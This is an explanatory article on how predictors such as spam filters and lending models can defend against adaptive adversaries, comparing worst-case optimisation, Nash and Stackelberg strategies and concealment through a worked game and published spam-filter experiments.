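# How predictors can defend themselves against adversaries who adapt: worst-case optimisation, equilibrium strategies and concealment

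## The prediction game and the three defences

A predictor is a rule that turns observed features into a prediction or a decision. A spam filter uses the contents of an email to decide whether to deliver it, and a lender's scoring rule uses an applicant's accounts to estimate the chance of repayment. A patrol schedule also counts, because it depends on a guess about where an attacker will strike. People who lose by the prediction often have some control over the features, and they use it. Researchers call these people adversaries, though some are ordinary applicants tidying up their finances before asking for a loan. An adaptive adversary changes their behaviour, or the data that record it, in response to what they know or infer about the predictor.

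A designer who expects this has three broad options. Robust optimisation means choosing the rule that does least badly when the adversary does as much damage as they can. The game-theoretic option is to work out what the adversary wants and choose a rule that does well when they respond sensibly. Concealment means keeping some or all of the rule secret from the people it judges. Each option relies on an assumption about the adversary that could be wrong, and a game small enough to solve by hand shows how these assumptions differ.

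### Why a rule fitted to past data fails

Standard machine learning assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) starts from the failure of that assumption. Spammers write their message templates to score low on current filters, and card fraudsters keep the size and number of their purchases below the levels that trigger an alert. A filter can therefore fail even if it fitted the old data well. Spammers had no reason to avoid a word that marked spam last year until the filter began to penalise it.

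Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a forecast published with enough authority changes the economy it describes and so cannot be relied on. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, Herbert Simon showed that a public forecast can still come true after it changes the outcome. Let $R(\hat{y})$ be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast $\hat{y}$. If $R$ is continuous and both quantities lie between 0 and 1, the graph of $R$ must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the outcome equals the forecast. The proof depends on the continuity of $R$, which matters below.

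Performative prediction, the modern version of the idea, replaces the single forecast with a rule that has parameters $\theta$, and writes $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears once the rule is in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two targets. A stable rule is the best rule for the data it produces, so the designer sees no reason in that data to change it. An optimal rule has the smallest error after deployment, once everyone has responded to it. The two differ in a small lending model that *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2025) adapts from earlier work. An applicant has a feature $x$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$ and repays with probability $\tfrac12 + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$, where $\theta$ is the weight the bank gives the feature and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly applicants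 respond to that weight. The bank predicts $\tfrac12 + \theta x$, and its loss is the squared error. The stable weight is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal weight is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. If $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$, a bank that starts at zero and refits after each round moves to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at 0.25 with an error of 0.1875. The optimal weight is 0.33, with an error of about 0.183. The gap is small here, but the bank will never find the optimal weight by refitting, because at 0.25 the best fit to each new batch of data is the weight it already uses.

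Repeated refitting does at least converge in that model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a 2020 theorem by Perdomo and colleagues that gives sufficient conditions for this. The loss must be strongly convex in the rule's parameters (with constant $\gamma$) and smooth in the data (with constant $\beta$), and the data must move by less than $\gamma/\beta$ for each unit of change in the rule. If any of these conditions fails, convergence is no longer guaranteed. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, treats deliberate attacks on a model as another case of this loop of refitting and shifting data. But an attacker is likely to respond abruptly, switching from one trick to another as soon as doing so is to their advantage.

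### What defines the game

What a designer should do instead depends on who moves first, what each side sees before moving, and how far their interests conflict.

The first two are easy to confuse. Game theorists call a game simultaneous when each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, even if one moves earlier. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) calls these games of prior commitment for that reason. A filter deployed in January and an attack begun in June are simultaneous moves if the attacker learned nothing about the filter in between. If the attacker could study the filter, the game is a Stackelberg game, with the designer as leader and the attacker as follower. It is named after the economist who modelled firms that commit to an output before their rivals do.

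Much of the early work on adversarial learning assumed a zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is exactly the other's gain. Brückner and Scheffer object that this misdescribes most real opponents, because a fraudster, for example, wants to profit from stolen account details, which conflicts with an email provider's wish for clean inboxes but is not its exact opposite. Attackers also spend money and effort that the designer does not gain, so a game that counts this spending is not zero-sum.

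In this example, a filter can rely on one of two features of a message, A or B, and an adversary can disguise one of them. If the filter relies on A and the adversary disguises A, the filter loses 6. If it relies on B and the adversary disguises B, it loses 3. Otherwise it loses nothing. The adversary gains whatever the filter loses, minus the effort of the disguise, which is 0 for A and 2 for B. In each cell below, the filter's loss comes first and the adversary's gain second.

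| | Adversary disguises A | Adversary disguises B |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter relies on A** | 6, 6 | 0, −2 |
| **Filter relies on B** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

The designer may also randomise, relying on A with probability $p$ for each message and on B otherwise. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, and a fixed choice a pure one. Write $L$ for the filter's expected loss and $G$ for the adversary's expected gain:

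$$L(p, A) = 6p, \qquad L(p, B) = 3(1-p)$$

$$G(p, A) = 6p, \qquad G(p, B) = 3(1-p) - 2 = 1 - 3p$$

Refitting does badly in this game. Suppose the filter relies on A. The adversary disguises A, the new data show that A has stopped working, and the designer switches to B. Disguising B now earns the adversary 1 and disguising A earns nothing, so the adversary switches too, and the designer refits and returns to A. No fixed choice is stable, because the adversary's reply jumps from one feature to the other instead of changing continuously. Each time the adversary catches up, the filter loses 6 if it relies on A or 3 if it relies on B, an average of 4.5. A designer who had picked B on the first day and never refitted would lose 3.

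### Robust optimisation

In robust optimisation the designer writes down a set $U$ of things the adversary might do, the uncertainty set, and assumes the worst of them:

$$p^{R} \in \arg\min_{p}\ \max_{a \in U}\ L(p, a)$$

Robust optimisation dates from work by Soyster in 1973. It is also used where there is no adversary, whenever an engineer knows the range of a quantity but not its probabilities. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) contrasts it with stochastic optimisation, which starts from a probability distribution over the unknowns rather than just the set of values they can take.

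In the example, $U$ contains two actions, disguise A and disguise B. Among fixed choices, A can lose up to 6 and B up to 3, so B is better. Randomising can reduce the worst-case loss further. For a given $p$, that loss is the larger of $6p$ and $3(1-p)$. The first rises with $p$ and the second falls, so the worst case is smallest where they are equal. Solving $6p = 3 - 3p$ gives $p = 1/3$ and a loss of 2, whichever feature the adversary disguises.

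Could a cleverer mix do better than 2? John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 settles the matter. Let $q$ be the probability with which the adversary disguises A. The theorem holds that when both sides may randomise over finitely many actions,

$$\min_{p}\ \max_{q}\ L(p, q) = \max_{q}\ \min_{p}\ L(p, q)$$

On the left the filter moves first and the adversary sees its probabilities. On the right the order is reversed. With fixed choices the left side is 3 and the right side is 0, because whoever moves second has a large advantage. Mixed strategies remove that advantage. An adversary trying to do harm can disguise A one time in three, and then the expected loss is $6 \times \tfrac13 = 2$ from relying on A and $3 \times \tfrac23 = 2$ from relying on B. The filter cannot push its loss below 2 against that adversary, and no adversary can push it above 2 when $p = 1/3$. This common number is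 the value of the game. In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer (2016) gives the intuition that, in repeated play, a player doing worse than the value should switch to the strategy that guarantees it.

This calculation leaves out what the adversary gives up by disguising B. The designer assumes an adversary who wants the filter to fail and will accept any loss to achieve that, whatever the real adversary wants. This assumption makes the guarantee strong, but it is also why Brückner and Scheffer find minimax strategies too pessimistic in many applications.

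But the guarantee depends on $U$. A designer who believes that nobody can disguise B will include only "disguise A" in the set, always rely on B and expect to lose nothing. If the belief is wrong, the loss is 3. A set can also be too large. Suppose the designer allows for an adversary who disguises both features at once. The worst-case loss becomes $6p + 3(1-p) = 3 + 3p$, so the best choice is always to rely on B, with a worst-case loss of 3. If the adversary can in fact disguise only one feature, a mix would have limited the loss to 2. *A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2015) warns in general terms that a very large set can make the decision too conservative to be practical, while *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* reports that robust solutions are often close to those of stochastic methods. Both can be right, because the outcome depends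 on who chose the set and how well they knew the problem.

### Nash equilibrium

A designer who knows something about the adversary's motives can use it. The best response to a strategy is the action that serves a player best given that strategy, and a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other:

$$p^{*} \in \arg\min_{p}\ L(p, q^{*}), \qquad q^{*} \in \arg\max_{q}\ G(p^{*}, q)$$

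An equilibrium is the standard solution for a simultaneous game because neither player would regret their choice on learning what the other was doing. The chase between A and B showed that the example has no equilibrium in fixed choices, so both sides must randomise, and a player randomises willingly only when indifferent between the options. The adversary is indifferent when $6p = 1 - 3p$, which gives $p = 1/9$. The filter is indifferent when $6q = 3(1-q)$, which gives $q = 1/3$. At these values, the filter's loss is 2 and the adversary's gain is $2/3$.

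So the filter loses the same amount at equilibrium as with the worst-case strategy, though its mix is different. In a game this small, the losses match because the adversary's equilibrium mix must leave the filter indifferent, and a purely malicious adversary would choose that same mix. But $p = 1/9$ does not guarantee that loss. If the adversary disguises B every time, a filter at $1/9$ loses $3 \times \tfrac89 \approx 2.67$, while a filter at $1/3$ still loses 2.

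Brückner and Scheffer list three conditions under which playing the Nash strategy makes sense for the learner. The adversary must be rational and play their own part of the equilibrium. The equilibrium must be unique, since a strategy taken from one equilibrium can do very badly against a strategy taken from another. And the adversary must know nothing about the model before generating their data, which fails as soon as they can send test messages and see which get through. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, add that an adversary who cannot see the defender's strategy needs to know the defender's payoffs to deduce it, and they doubt that real attackers know these payoffs.

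None of these distinctions matters in a zero-sum game. If disguising B did not reduce the adversary's payoff, the adversary would be indifferent at $p = 1/3$, and the Nash and worst-case strategies would be the same. Korzhyk and colleagues note that the concepts diverge in games that are not zero-sum, where even "minimax" and "maximin" refer to different strategies. In the two-feature game, minimising the adversary's best gain gives $p = 1/9$, while minimising the filter's own worst loss gives $p = 1/3$.

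### Open commitment

Suppose now that the adversary can see the probabilities. The designer commits first, the adversary observes and best-responds, and the designer chooses with that response in mind. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium:

$$p^{S} \in \arg\min_{p}\ L\big(p, a(p)\big), \qquad a(p) \in \arg\max_{a}\ G(p, a)$$

The adversary disguises A when $6p > 1 - 3p$, that is, when $p > 1/9$, and the filter then loses $6p$. At lower values of $p$ they disguise B, and the filter loses more than 2.67. The designer should therefore publish a probability just above $1/9$. The adversary then takes the free disguise, A, and the filter loses only about 0.67 because it seldom relies on A.

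This is a third of the loss at equilibrium, with practically the same mix. The difference comes from the adversary, who disguises B two times out of three in the simultaneous game. Under open commitment, the adversary can see that A is the slightly better choice and disguises it every time. Publishing the mix helps the filter because the designer wants the adversary to choose A.

The designer's difficulty is staying committed. Once the adversary has settled on A, the designer could cut the loss to zero by relying on B for every message, and an adversary who expects this will go back to disguising B. Conitzer likewise points out that announcing a strategy changes nothing if the player can back out of it. The commitment has to be binding, or the designer has to be known for keeping to it. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) gives reputation as the usual justification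 for assuming commitment, since a defender whose behaviour others can watch over time becomes known for a particular mix. If nobody can observe the actions, Conitzer regards Nash equilibrium as arguably the more natural model.

A leader who can make a binding commitment never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium, because they could commit to their Nash strategy and the follower's equilibrium reply would still be a best response. (This assumes that a follower with several equally good replies picks the one the leader prefers.) In a zero-sum game, commitment neither helps nor hurts, by the minimax theorem. Otherwise, how much it helps depends on the adversary's costs. If disguising B costs $c$, with $c$ between 0 and 3, the adversary is indifferent at $p = (3-c)/9$ and open commitment loses about $2 - \tfrac{2c}{3}$. The Nash loss stays at 2, because the adversary's equilibrium mix depends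 only on the filter's losses, which do not include $c$. The designer therefore gains about $\tfrac{2c}{3}$ by publishing the strategy, and this gain comes entirely from knowing that disguising B is costly for the adversary.

### When the designer misjudges the cost

That knowledge may be wrong. Suppose the designer believes that disguising B costs 2 and publishes a probability just above $1/9$, but the true cost is 1. The adversary gains $3 \times \tfrac89 - 1 \approx 1.67$ by disguising B and only 0.67 by disguising A, so they disguise B. The filter then loses about 2.67, which is more than the maximum loss of 2 that the worst-case strategy guarantees without any knowledge of costs.

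An error of one unit in a single cost has quadrupled the loss. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) show in *Pure or Unstable* that such fragility is typical. They call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another reply that is just as good for the follower but worse for the leader. They fix the follower's payoffs, draw the leader's at random from any continuous distribution, and prove that with probability one the optimal commitment is unique and is either a pure strategy or a mixed and unstable one. Zero-sum games are an exception, but they have probability zero in such a draw. The two-feature game shows why optimal commitments can be unstable. The filter's best commitment is $p = 1/9$, exactly where the adversary switches replies, because any safety margin would increase the filter's loss. The adversary is indifferent at that point, and the filter loses 0.67 or 2.67 depending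 on how they break the tie.

A designer can raise $p$ to widen the margin by which the adversary prefers disguising A to disguising B. When B costs 2, this margin is $6p - (1 - 3p) = 9p - 1$, so raising $p$ by 0.1 adds 0.6 to the filter's expected loss and 0.9 to what the adversary would give up by choosing B. At $p = 0.12$ the margin is only 0.08, and a slightly careless or spiteful adversary can do real harm while giving up almost nothing. A probability just above $2/9$ gives a margin of a little over 1, enough to keep the adversary choosing A if the true cost of B is anywhere from 1 upwards, and the loss is then about 1.33 whether the cost is 1 or 2. This is robust optimisation again, with the uncertainty set drawn around the adversary's costs instead of their actions. It seems a sensible compromise where the designer can put reliable bounds on the cost, though Bulinski and colleagues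 caution that robust methods of this kind do not scale well to large games.

### Randomising is not hiding

Randomisation does not depend on keeping the strategy secret, though the two are easy to confuse because the adversary is still missing some information. If the designer publishes $p = 1/3$, the adversary knows the whole strategy but not which feature the filter will use on the next message. The designer doesn't know that either until the draw. Conitzer warns against a related mistake, which is to confuse committing to a mixed strategy with tossing a coin to decide which pure strategy to commit to. In the second case, the follower sees how the coin landed before replying.

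The two-feature game shows how much that difference matters. An adversary who can see each draw disguises whichever feature the filter is about to use. Disguising B is still worthwhile, since the adversary gains 1 by it. At $p = 1/3$ the filter then loses 6 a third of the time and 3 otherwise, an average of 4. At $p = 1/9$ the average loss is about 3.33. Both are worse than the loss of 3 from relying on B every time, so a designer with a predictable random number generator would do better not to randomise.

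Cryptographers follow a rule that the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883, that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon later put it as the assumption that the enemy knows the system. Many people handle a system over many years, and some of them will sell it or lose it, whereas a key is small and easy to replace. In a randomised filter, the published probabilities correspond to the system and each draw corresponds to the key. A leaked draw lets the adversary get one message through, whereas a leaked secret rule keeps harming the designer until someone builds a new one.

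Kerckhoffs's principle applies only partly to predictors, though. Unlike a good cipher, a predictor often works less well once it is published, because people can change the features it relies on. Even the best published rule may be less accurate than a secret one would be while the secret lasts. The principle is a reason to work out how a rule would perform in public, but it does not settle whether to publish it.

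### Concealment

A person who cannot see the rule responds to what they believe about it. Let $b$ be the adversary's estimate of the probability that the filter relies on A. The designer who conceals then solves

$$p^{C} \in \arg\min_{p}\ L\big(p, a(b)\big), \qquad a(b) \in \arg\max_{a}\ G(b, a)$$

The only change from the Stackelberg formula is that the adversary's reply depends on $b$ and no longer on $p$. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues write down the general version for learned models. The institution decides with a model $\theta_M$ while people respond to a disclosed model $\theta_D$, and its expected loss is

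$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_D)}\big[\ell(z; \theta_M)\big]$$

An institution that controls both models can never do worse than an honest one, because it can always choose to make them the same. In the earlier lending example, with the same numbers, a bank that announces a weight of 1 but secretly uses 0.4 reduces its error to 0.09, about half that of the best honest rule. This goes well beyond withholding a rule, and Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues call it deception. They define a cost of deception to the people the institution makes predictions about, and show that letting institutions weigh this cost for themselves does not protect those people enough.

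Plain withholding is the milder case. Suppose the filter secretly relies on B for every message, and the adversary, having no information, thinks it equally likely to rely on A or B. They expect to gain $6 \times \tfrac12 = 3$ from disguising A and $3 \times \tfrac12 - 2 = -0.5$ from disguising B. They therefore disguise A, and the filter loses nothing, the best result of any defence so far. The adversary's belief can also vary quite widely without changing this result, since they will disguise A whenever they put the probability that the filter relies on A above $1/9$.

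If the secret leaks, the adversary disguises B and the filter loses 3. If a leak has probability $\lambda$, the expected loss is $3\lambda$. Secrecy beats open commitment only if $3\lambda < 2/3$, or $\lambda < 2/9$. It beats the worst-case strategy as long as $\lambda < 2/3$. A designer who trusts neither their secrecy nor their estimate of the adversary's costs can still use the worst-case strategy, which guarantees a loss of at most 2.

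Besides assuming no leaks, the calculation assumed that the adversary treats the hidden choice as a coin toss. A more thoughtful adversary would ask what the designer is likely to choose. B is the obvious answer, since the filter loses half as much from a mistake on B, so the adversary disguises B. A designer who foresees this switches to A, an adversary who foresees that switch disguises A, and the reasoning settles only at the Nash equilibrium, where the filter relies on A one time in nine and loses 2. That is three times what it would have lost by publishing its rule, even though nothing has leaked. Later work on lending defines the price of opacity as the predictor's error under a hidden rule minus its error under the same rule made public. A similar comparison, between the best hidden rule and the best public one, shows that hiding reduces the filter's loss by 0.67 against the adversary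 who assumes a coin toss but raises it by 1.33 against the one who anticipates the designer's choice.

Hiding can still help against an attacker who reasons carefully if the designer has something to hide besides the choice itself. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) describes a small police station that guards three districts and is equally likely to have one patrol unit or two on any given day. The police lose 12 if either of the first two districts is attacked while unguarded, and 2 if the third is. The attacker gains the same amount, so the game is zero-sum. If the station reveals its strength and its strategy, it loses 6 on weak days and 1.5 on strong days. If it instead puts the second unit in plain clothes, the attacker sees one unit every day and knows there may be another. The attacker's best response is to treat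 the two possibilities as equally likely and attack one of the two valuable districts. The police still lose 6 on weak days, but they lose nothing on strong days because both of those districts are guarded.

Guo and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games of this type secrecy never does worse than open commitment. But when they change one number, so that the police gain 8 by catching the attacker in the third district, open commitment does better. An open strategy on strong days now draws the attacker to that district and gains the police 0.5, while the plainclothes unit still gains them nothing. In their experiments, secrecy does better only when the two sides' interests are almost exactly opposed, and commitment does better once the adversary has preferences that the designer can use to influence its choices.

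## Spam filters: the three kinds of model on the same email

Early spam filters that learned from examples worked well until spammers began to evade them by padding messages with innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Providers changed their filters to catch these tricks, and spammers moved on to others. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled this contest as a formal game, which to their knowledge nobody had done systematically before. Later researchers built worst-case, Nash and Stackelberg filters and ran them on the same archives of email, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the three.

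### A spammer who pays for every word

In the 2004 game, the designer gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes, and loses much more by blocking a real message than by delivering spam. The spammer, who can change only spam messages, gains a fixed amount from each one that gets through and loses some utility for each change.

Dalvi and colleagues decided against looking for a Nash equilibrium. They proved that one exists in a simple version of the game, where changing one message into another either carries a penalty of one unit or is impossible. But computing it requires the exact probability of every possible message. In the general game, the number of possible filters grows doubly exponentially with the number of features, and the best known algorithms take time exponential in the number of options. They also thought it highly unrealistic to expect spammers to play optimally.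 Instead, they worked out three moves: the designer trains an ordinary filter, the spammer finds the best disguise against it, and the designer finds the best filter against that disguise.

The ordinary filter is naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each feature $x_i$ of a message as if the features were independent:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{real}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{real})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid\text{real})}$$

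The filter blocks the message when the total evidence of spam passes a threshold, which depends on how harmful each of the two kinds of mistake is. The spammer looks for the set of changes that brings the total below the threshold with the least loss to himself, and makes them only if that loss is smaller than his gain from a delivery. Finding these changes is a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard in general but quick to solve once the evidence is rounded to whole numbers.

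The designer's reply changes a single term. Let $A(x)$ be the message that the spammer sends in place of $x$. The probability that a spam message arrives in the form $x'$ is then

$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam}) = \sum_{x\,:\,A(x)=x'} P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

A message that falls just under the old threshold because of a few innocent words now looks suspicious, since many disguised messages would end up there.

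Dalvi and colleagues tested an ordinary spam filter and an adversary-aware one on Ling-Spam, an archive of a linguistics mailing list with 2,412 real messages and 481 spam. In one test, the simulated spammer could add words to its messages, losing 1 point for each word added and gaining 20 for each message delivered. With the smallest of three penalties for blocking real mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the spammer altered them and all 481 afterwards. The adversary-aware filter missed 93. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adversary-aware one 164.

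False alarms also fell, from two to none in the word-adding test, because the new filter is designed for a spammer who adapts optimally. Such a spammer never sends a message that the ordinary filter would block if disguising it is worth the effort, so the new filter treats any such message as real. It therefore delivers a few innocent messages that the ordinary filter blocked, but it would also deliver the crudest spam from anyone who hadn't adapted. In the word-adding test, disguise was worth the effort for every message that the ordinary filter caught. By the formula, the new filter would let all 387 of them through if they arrived unaltered. Running the ordinary filter alongside the new one would close this gap but bring back the false alarms.

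Dalvi and colleagues also repeated the game, with the spammer relearning the filter after each round. The adversary-aware filter beat naive Bayes in every round. The words that spammers used as padding in one round became common in spam, so they stopped counting as evidence of legitimate email and spammers dropped them. A round later they counted as evidence of legitimate email again. The filter's performance kept alternating between two values, much as the designer in the two-feature game went back and forth between A and B.

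### Worst-case filters

A designer who does not want to guess how spammers reason can use robust optimisation, such as the minimax probability machine that Lanckriet and colleagues published in 2002. Its uncertainty set contains every distribution of the features that has a given mean and covariance for each class. The designer picks the linear rule with the smallest worst-case chance of error over all these distributions. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, describe this geometrically. Each class has an ellipsoid around its mean, shaped by its covariance. Both ellipsoids grow at the same rate until they touch, and the decision boundary is the plane tangent to both at that point.

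Suppose the filter uses one feature, on which real mail has an average score of 0 and spam an average of 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. The boundary is at 2, two standard deviations from either mean. A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most $1/(1+2^2)$, or 20%, of either class falls on the wrong side, whatever the shape of the distributions. If both distributions were normal, the figure would be about 2.3%. The bound is nearly nine times as high because it also covers strange distributions that may never occur.

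Globerson and Roweis (2006) described the uncertainty set in terms of what an adversary does to a message, which in their model is to delete features. The designer minimises the loss from the most damaging deletions. Suppose a filter blocks messages that score above 5, and a spam message contains four telltale words. If one word has a weight of 6 and the others 1 each, the message scores 9, but deleting the heavy word cuts the score to 3 and the message gets through. If each word weighs 2.25, the message also scores 9, but any single deletion leaves it at 6.75, so it is still blocked. Training against deletion pushes a filter towards the second set of weights. Later versions of the method also cover added and rescaled features. They use a support vector machine, a standard classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, and the worst-case version is called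 the invariant support vector machine.

### Two cost functions

These filters leave out what the spammer wants. Spammers want their mail delivered, and they gain nothing when a filter blocks somebody's wedding invitation. The models that Brückner and Scheffer developed, partly with the mathematician Christian Kanzow, give each side its own costs. Take $n$ old messages with features $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, equal to $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for real mail. The filter has weights $w$ and blocks a message when its score $w^\top x$ is positive. Senders replace each $x_i$ with $x'_i$. The designer's cost $C_F$ and the senders' cost $C_S$ are

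$$C_F(w, x') = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\ell_F(w^\top x'_i,\, y_i) + \frac{\rho_F}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

$$C_S(w, x') = \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i\,\ell_S(w^\top x'_i,\, y_i) + \frac{\rho_S}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x'_i - x_i\rVert^2$$

In the designer's cost, $\ell_F$ penalises mistakes on the rewritten messages, and the last term discourages large weights. In the senders' cost, $\ell_S$ penalises failure to deliver, and the last term is the manipulation cost, which rises with the square of the distance a message moves. The factors $c_i$ and $d_i$ let some messages count more than others. A larger $\rho_S$ means that the same rewrite adds more to the senders' cost.

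The model combines everyone who sends mail, honest or not, into a single player. A natural choice for this player's loss is $\ell_S = \log(1+e^{z})$, where $z$ is the message's score. This loss rises with the score for both spam and real mail, because all senders want their mail to arrive. The two sides' interests therefore conflict over spam and agree over real mail.

### Nash filters and their need for secrecy

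The Nash version treats the contest as a simultaneous game. Brückner and Scheffer set three conditions for playing its equilibrium: the adversary must be rational, the adversary must have no information about the filter, and the equilibrium must be unique. In 2009 they published a theorem meant to guarantee uniqueness, but Kanzow found that the proof wrongly assumed that a property of two matrices carries over to their sum. The three published a corrected theorem in 2012.

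An equilibrium exists if the losses are convex and smooth, the penalty terms are strongly convex, and each side chooses from a bounded, closed and convex set. For it to be unique, the two losses must also have the same curvature at every score, which Brückner and colleagues call a crucial restriction. The cost factors must also meet a technical condition, and the two penalties must be large enough together. With logistic losses and equal weights on all messages, $\rho_F\rho_S \ge 1$ is sufficient. If spammers can rewrite their mail easily, so that $\rho_S$ is small, the designer must restrain the filter's weights more strongly. This makes sense in practice, because old mail is then a poor guide to new mail.

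Assuming that the spammer is rational is a strong assumption. Brückner and colleagues assume that each side knows the other's cost function and options, so the spammer must know what the provider is trying to minimise while having no access to the filter.

This lack of access is a form of concealment, and the case for the Nash filter depends on it. If the filter leaked, a rational spammer would not behave differently, because their equilibrium reply is already the best one to that filter. But a designer who knows that spammers will see the filter may do better with a different one, as in the two-feature game. The Nash filter corresponds to the stable rule in performative prediction, and the Stackelberg filter to the optimal one.

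These authors differ on whether spammers have this information. In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer pointed out that a spammer can probe a filter with test messages. A year later, Brückner and colleagues called full disclosure a pessimistic assumption, because email providers and card companies do not publish full accounts of their defences. Both points are true, and real spammers probably have some of this information but not all of it.

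### Stackelberg filters and how to solve for them

The Stackelberg filter assumes that senders see the weights and respond to them. The designer solves

$$\min_w\ \max_{x'}\ C_F(w, x') \quad\text{subject to}\quad x' \in \arg\min_{u}\ C_S(w, u)$$

Taking the maximum means assuming that senders with several equally good replies choose the one that is worst for the designer. The problem is bilevel, meaning that one optimisation contains another. Such problems are NP-hard even when every function in them is linear, so general methods are practical only for small cases.

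Brückner and Scheffer make theirs solvable by letting senders move a message anywhere in the space of features. If $\ell_S$ is convex and smooth, a sender's best reply is then unique, and it is where the derivative of their cost equals zero:

$$d_i\,\ell_S'(w^\top x'_i,\, y_i)\,w + \frac{\rho_S}{n}(x'_i - x_i) = 0$$

The first term is a multiple of $w$, so the second must be too. Every message therefore moves in a straight line along the filter's own weights:

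$$x'_i = x_i + \tau_i w, \qquad \tau_i = -\frac{n\,d_i}{\rho_S}\,\ell_S'\big(w^\top x_i + \tau_i\lVert w\rVert^2,\, y_i\big)$$

One number $\tau_i$ per message describes the reply, which removes the inner optimisation. The solver no longer has to search over rewritten messages with hundreds of thousands of features each. The remaining problem is not convex, but standard software can find a locally optimal solution.

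In the simplest case, senders' losses rise in proportion to the score and every message counts equally. Then $\tau_i = -1/\rho_S$, and every score falls by $\kappa = \lVert w\rVert^2/\rho_S$. A support vector machine is normally trained to give spam a score of at least 1 and real mail a score of at most $-1$. To allow for the fall in scores, it must give old spam at least $1+\kappa$, so that the spam still scores at least 1 after rewriting, while old real mail need only score $-(1-\kappa)$ or less. As the penalty for rewriting grows, $\kappa$ shrinks towards zero and the filter approaches an ordinary support vector machine.

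This convenience makes the model less realistic, because an email either contains a word or does not, but the solution may involve adding a third of a word. In their work on the Nash model, Brückner and colleagues expect that this extra freedom typically makes a filter more defensive than necessary, though still less defensive than a worst-case filter.

The worst-case filter is a special case of the same model. Set $d_i = c_i$ and $\ell_S = -\ell_F$, so that senders gain from exactly the mistakes that hurt the designer. Minimising the senders' cost now means maximising the designer's loss, minus the cost of rewriting. Brückner and Scheffer show that the problem can be restated as

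$$\min_w\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \max_{x'_i \in U_i} \ell_F(w^\top x'_i,\, y_i) + \frac{\rho_F}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where the uncertainty set $U_i$ contains rewritten versions of message $i$, and the cost of rewriting determines how far they can lie from the original. With the loss that support vector machines use, this becomes an instance of the invariant support vector machine. The shortcut no longer works, however, because $-\ell_F$ is not convex, so the solver has to find the worst rewriting again at every step.

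The pessimism comes from setting $\ell_S = -\ell_F$, which makes senders benefit when the filter blocks real mail. The model therefore has honest people rewriting their messages to look like spam. With the logistic loss, they have no such incentive. Brückner and Scheffer counted the edits in the logistic model's solution. At one setting of the rewriting cost, senders added 14.6 words to the average spam message and deleted 17.6, compared with 1.4 added and 1.6 deleted for the average real message. When the rewriting cost was 16 times as high, they changed about 16 words in each spam message and left real mail unchanged.

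### Four archives of old mail

Brückner and Scheffer compared these filters on four archives. One came from an email provider and covered 2007 to 2010. Another combined public mailing lists with spam from a trap address between 1999 and 2006. The third was a private collection that included the authors' own mail from 2005 to 2010. The fourth, TREC 2007, is a public test set from the US standards institute and covers about three months. The archives held between 75,000 and 170,000 messages each.

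They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 real messages from the oldest 4,000 in an archive and tested it on the later mail, in date order. They repeated this 20 times with fresh samples of 400. They scored the filters by F-measure, which combines the share of blocked mail that is spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks. They cut each archive's later mail into 20 slices and tested, for every slice and every pair of filters, whether their F-measures differed significantly at the 5% level, which gave 80 comparisons for each pair. The table counts significant wins and losses for the filter named on the left. The remaining slices showed no significant difference.

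| | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Worst-case Stackelberg | Nash | Logistic Stackelberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Invariant support vector machine** | 64–2 | 41–3 | 39–10 | 6–40 | 18–30 |
| **Worst-case Stackelberg** | 50–8 | 29–0 | | 2–57 | 9–48 |
| **Nash** | 72–0 | 72–0 | 57–2 | | 14–16 |
| **Logistic Stackelberg** | 69–6 | 57–5 | 48–9 | 16–14 | |

Even the weakest of the game filters, worst-case Stackelberg, beat an ordinary support vector machine 50 to 8. Logistic regression is a fairer baseline, since it uses the same loss for the designer, and worst-case Stackelberg beat it 29 to 0, with most slices undecided. But worst-case Stackelberg lost to the Nash filter 2 to 57 and to the logistic Stackelberg filter 9 to 48. The invariant support vector machine, also a worst-case method, did better than worst-case Stackelberg but still lost clearly to the Nash and logistic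 Stackelberg filters. Modelling senders as having a motive of their own seems to have helped a good deal.

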